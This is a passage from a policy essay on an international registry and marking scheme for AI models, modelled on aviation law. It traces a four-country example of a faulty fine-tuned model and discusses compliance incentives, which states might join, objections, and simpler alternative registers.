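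2. **Country B.** The company registers its fine-tuned version and names A-0312 as the parent. B's regulator compares the weights with those of registered models. This would probably expose a missing parent, but not a teacher whose answers the company had used.
3. **Country C.** The host looks up B-5107, checks the hash before loading the files, and records the dates on which it serves them. If it quantises the model, it has to record that too, because the hash will no longer match. If the insurer simply rents machines and loads the files itself, the host may never look at them.
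4. **Country D.** The insurer prints the mark on its letters and stores the version number with each decision. An insurer that keeps no such log breaks the chain, and this may be the most common failure, since nobody notices a missing log until something goes wrong.

The mark makes little difference to the customer, who can complain to the insurer anyway, but it becomes useful to D's insurance regulator after forty similar complaints. The regulator can order the insurer to stop using the model straight away, then look up B-5107 and ask B's regulator to investigate. If the fault was in the fine-tuning, the company corrects it and B marks version 2.1 as withdrawn, so that hosts in every member state know to stop serving it. If the fault was in the base model, A's regulator can warn the owner of every model that lists A-0312 as a parent.

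All this depends on B answering D's letter. Article 21 of the Chicago Convention requires states to answer such requests about aircraft, and an AI scheme would need a similar duty. Even then, a host in a country outside the scheme could keep serving the withdrawn version.

### What would make firms comply

An airport can turn away an aircraft because aircraft have to land somewhere. A model can be downloaded without any official seeing it, so a government would have to refuse it later.

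A ban on business use of unregistered models reaches furthest. It covers a bank that runs downloaded weights on its own computers as well as one that pays for an online service, though an inspector might need a visit or a whistleblower to discover the downloaded weights. Such a ban could also run into legal trouble in the United States. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchases.

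Procurement is therefore the easiest place to start. If a government buys only products whose models carry a mark, its contractors will demand marked models from their suppliers, including models with published weights. Companies that sell nothing to governments could ignore the rule.

Model repositories are well placed to enforce marking because they can check a model before thousands of people have copied it. A site such as Hugging Face could require a mark from large developers, or show a warning on models without one. But a developer could avoid this by publishing the weights on its own website.

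Cloud providers can check a model's files before serving it to the public, and a handful of very large ones would be easy to regulate. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and that specialist firms already compete with Amazon and Microsoft in this business. According to Sharma, the Trump administration is reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so developers may know more about the big hosts than regulators do.

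Closed models are much easier to stop. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. No airport can impose a sanction that strong, and nobody could have switched off published weights in this way.

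The episode also showed that a blunt sanction can backfire. The next day the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare describes both releases as responses to the American order, which the department later reversed. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so at least GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready, but the order helped promote models that no government can switch off.

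Firms will register more willingly if they get something in return. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal to register AI agents in tiers. The basic tier only gives an agent an identifier. The next records the agent's function, its access to data and the deployer responsible for it, and rewards the deployer with legal protections. The Manhattan Institute brief suggests letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. A government could easily add registration to those terms.

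The best incentive might be less paperwork. A developer that now files separately in Brussels, New York, Seoul and Beijing would have a strong reason to support a scheme in which one registry entry was accepted everywhere. Airlines benefit similarly from the rule that states recognise each other's certificates.

### Which states would join?

Trager and colleagues say the main obstacle is that the great powers' interests diverge on AI, whereas they were broadly similar on aviation and civilian nuclear energy. A government might use inspections to learn what a rival's laboratories can do, and the rival would expect this. They therefore propose that each company's own government carry out the inspections, and that the international body check only whether that government does its job. They also suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, and starting with a small group of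 states if a broad agreement proves too slow.

An identifier requires much less disclosure than certification. A register entry contains a name, an address and a list of parent and teacher models. Almost none of this would help a competitor copy a model, except the list, which some companies would rather keep private.

China already publishes filing numbers for AI services, while the United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (2026). In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. But wanting more control over models does not mean that either would accept a shared register. China also has a rival venue in the new world AI cooperation organisation that Sharma mentions, which is headquartered in Shanghai. The most one could reasonably hope for is that each country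 lets its register link to the other's, without vouching for the other's entries.

Smaller states have more to gain from a scheme, and perhaps more to fear. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A made-in-China label would make such pressure easier to apply. A Malaysian mark would show that Malaysia had taken responsibility for the system, though the entry would still list DeepSeek as the parent. Sharma also describes Southeast Asian models that deliberately mix American and Chinese bases. Their makers would find it hard to join a scheme that forced them to pick one.

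Some governments would want to join but lack the staff to monitor companies. Trager and colleagues propose that the international body do this for them on request, while the state keeps the power to punish. ICAO offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries went there to train officials.

The most likely first members are probably the EU and countries such as South Korea, which already require some foreign developers to name a local representative. They could exchange entries without a new treaty. ICANN, the private body that manages internet domain names, was also set up without one.

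### Objections

Developers of open models have good reason to worry about the burden. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning Washington against broad restrictions on open models. A scheme could exempt hobbyists and require registration only from those who sell a model or exceed a high threshold. But if banks may use only marked models, a volunteer whose model becomes popular will soon get requests for a mark. The fairest solution is to let the bank register the model and accept responsibility for it.

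Labels can also stigmatise foreign products, and sometimes that is openly their purpose. The disclosure plan in the Reuters story, also carried by ChinaTechNews.com, is a "name and shame" campaign aimed only at Chinese models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) accuses Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground with the congressional bill to publicise the risks of foreign adversaries' models. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would presumably object to any such bill, but its complaint is reasonable when only one country's products must carry labels. A common format for every model, including American ones, would be fairer. It would also help to show the registering state on screen and keep the lineage in the register, though politicians could still look up the lineage and publicise it.

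A company might register in whichever state has the loosest requirements, as some shipowners do. As long as an entry only identifies a company and its model's parent models, a lenient state can do limited harm, mostly by accepting false addresses or leaving out parent models. Companies would have more reason to seek out a lenient state if registration included safety tests. Other states would then need a certification system like Trager's to refuse entries from states that check nothing.

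Military models would stay outside the scheme, as military aircraft stay outside the Chicago Convention. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, because they expect arms control to move slowly and think civilian rules could serve as a trial run. This leaves out some of the most dangerous systems, but it need not create a loophole for commercial ones, since a company's public model would stay registered even if an army used a private copy. If a military model leaked or went on sale, the first company to offer it to civilians would have to register it.

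The same rule would help with anonymous releases. McKernon and colleagues would require every developer of a qualifying model to have a legally recognisable entity behind it, but someone could still post weights on a file-sharing network under a false name. A business that wanted to use them would have to register the model in its own name and list its parents as "unknown" unless a fingerprint identified them. Most businesses would probably choose a different model. Criminals would use the weights without registering, and *AI Identification* puts such users outside its scope. Hadfield and colleagues argue that a registration rule still helps the police, because anyone who deliberately avoids it deserves a closer look.

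### Would a simpler register do?

A government could avoid most of these problems by registering companies instead of models, as the EU does with drone operators. How much it would lose by doing so depends on which companies it registers.

| What goes on the register | What it identifies in the four-country case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The laboratory in A; the company in B only if the law covers fine-tuners | The model in use, the host and the insurer |
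| Deployers | The insurer in D | The company in B, the laboratory in A and the model's lineage |
| Models with their parents | The models from A and B, and who is responsible for each | Where copies run, and which version wrote the letter |
| Hosts, with reports on what they serve | The host in C, and the model it ran on a given day | Who made the model, unless the report gives its mark |

Registering developers is easy because few companies train frontier models, but a register of developers identifies the organisation with the least power over the insurer's letter. The company in B might not appear in it. Fine-tuning a model on insurance claims, for example, would fall far below the threshold in New York's law.

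A register of deployers would identify the organisation that can stop the harm fastest, which is enough for an ordinary complaint. It fails when a flaw in a base model such as A-0312 affects many deployers, because it would list thousands of companies without showing which ones use a descendant of that model.

*AICat* (2025), which proposes a machine-readable catalogue of AI systems, found that companies registering a system in the EU's database of high-risk systems do not have to say which AI models the system contains. Adding a field for the model's mark would let a regulator search the database for every registered system built on A-0312 or its descendants.
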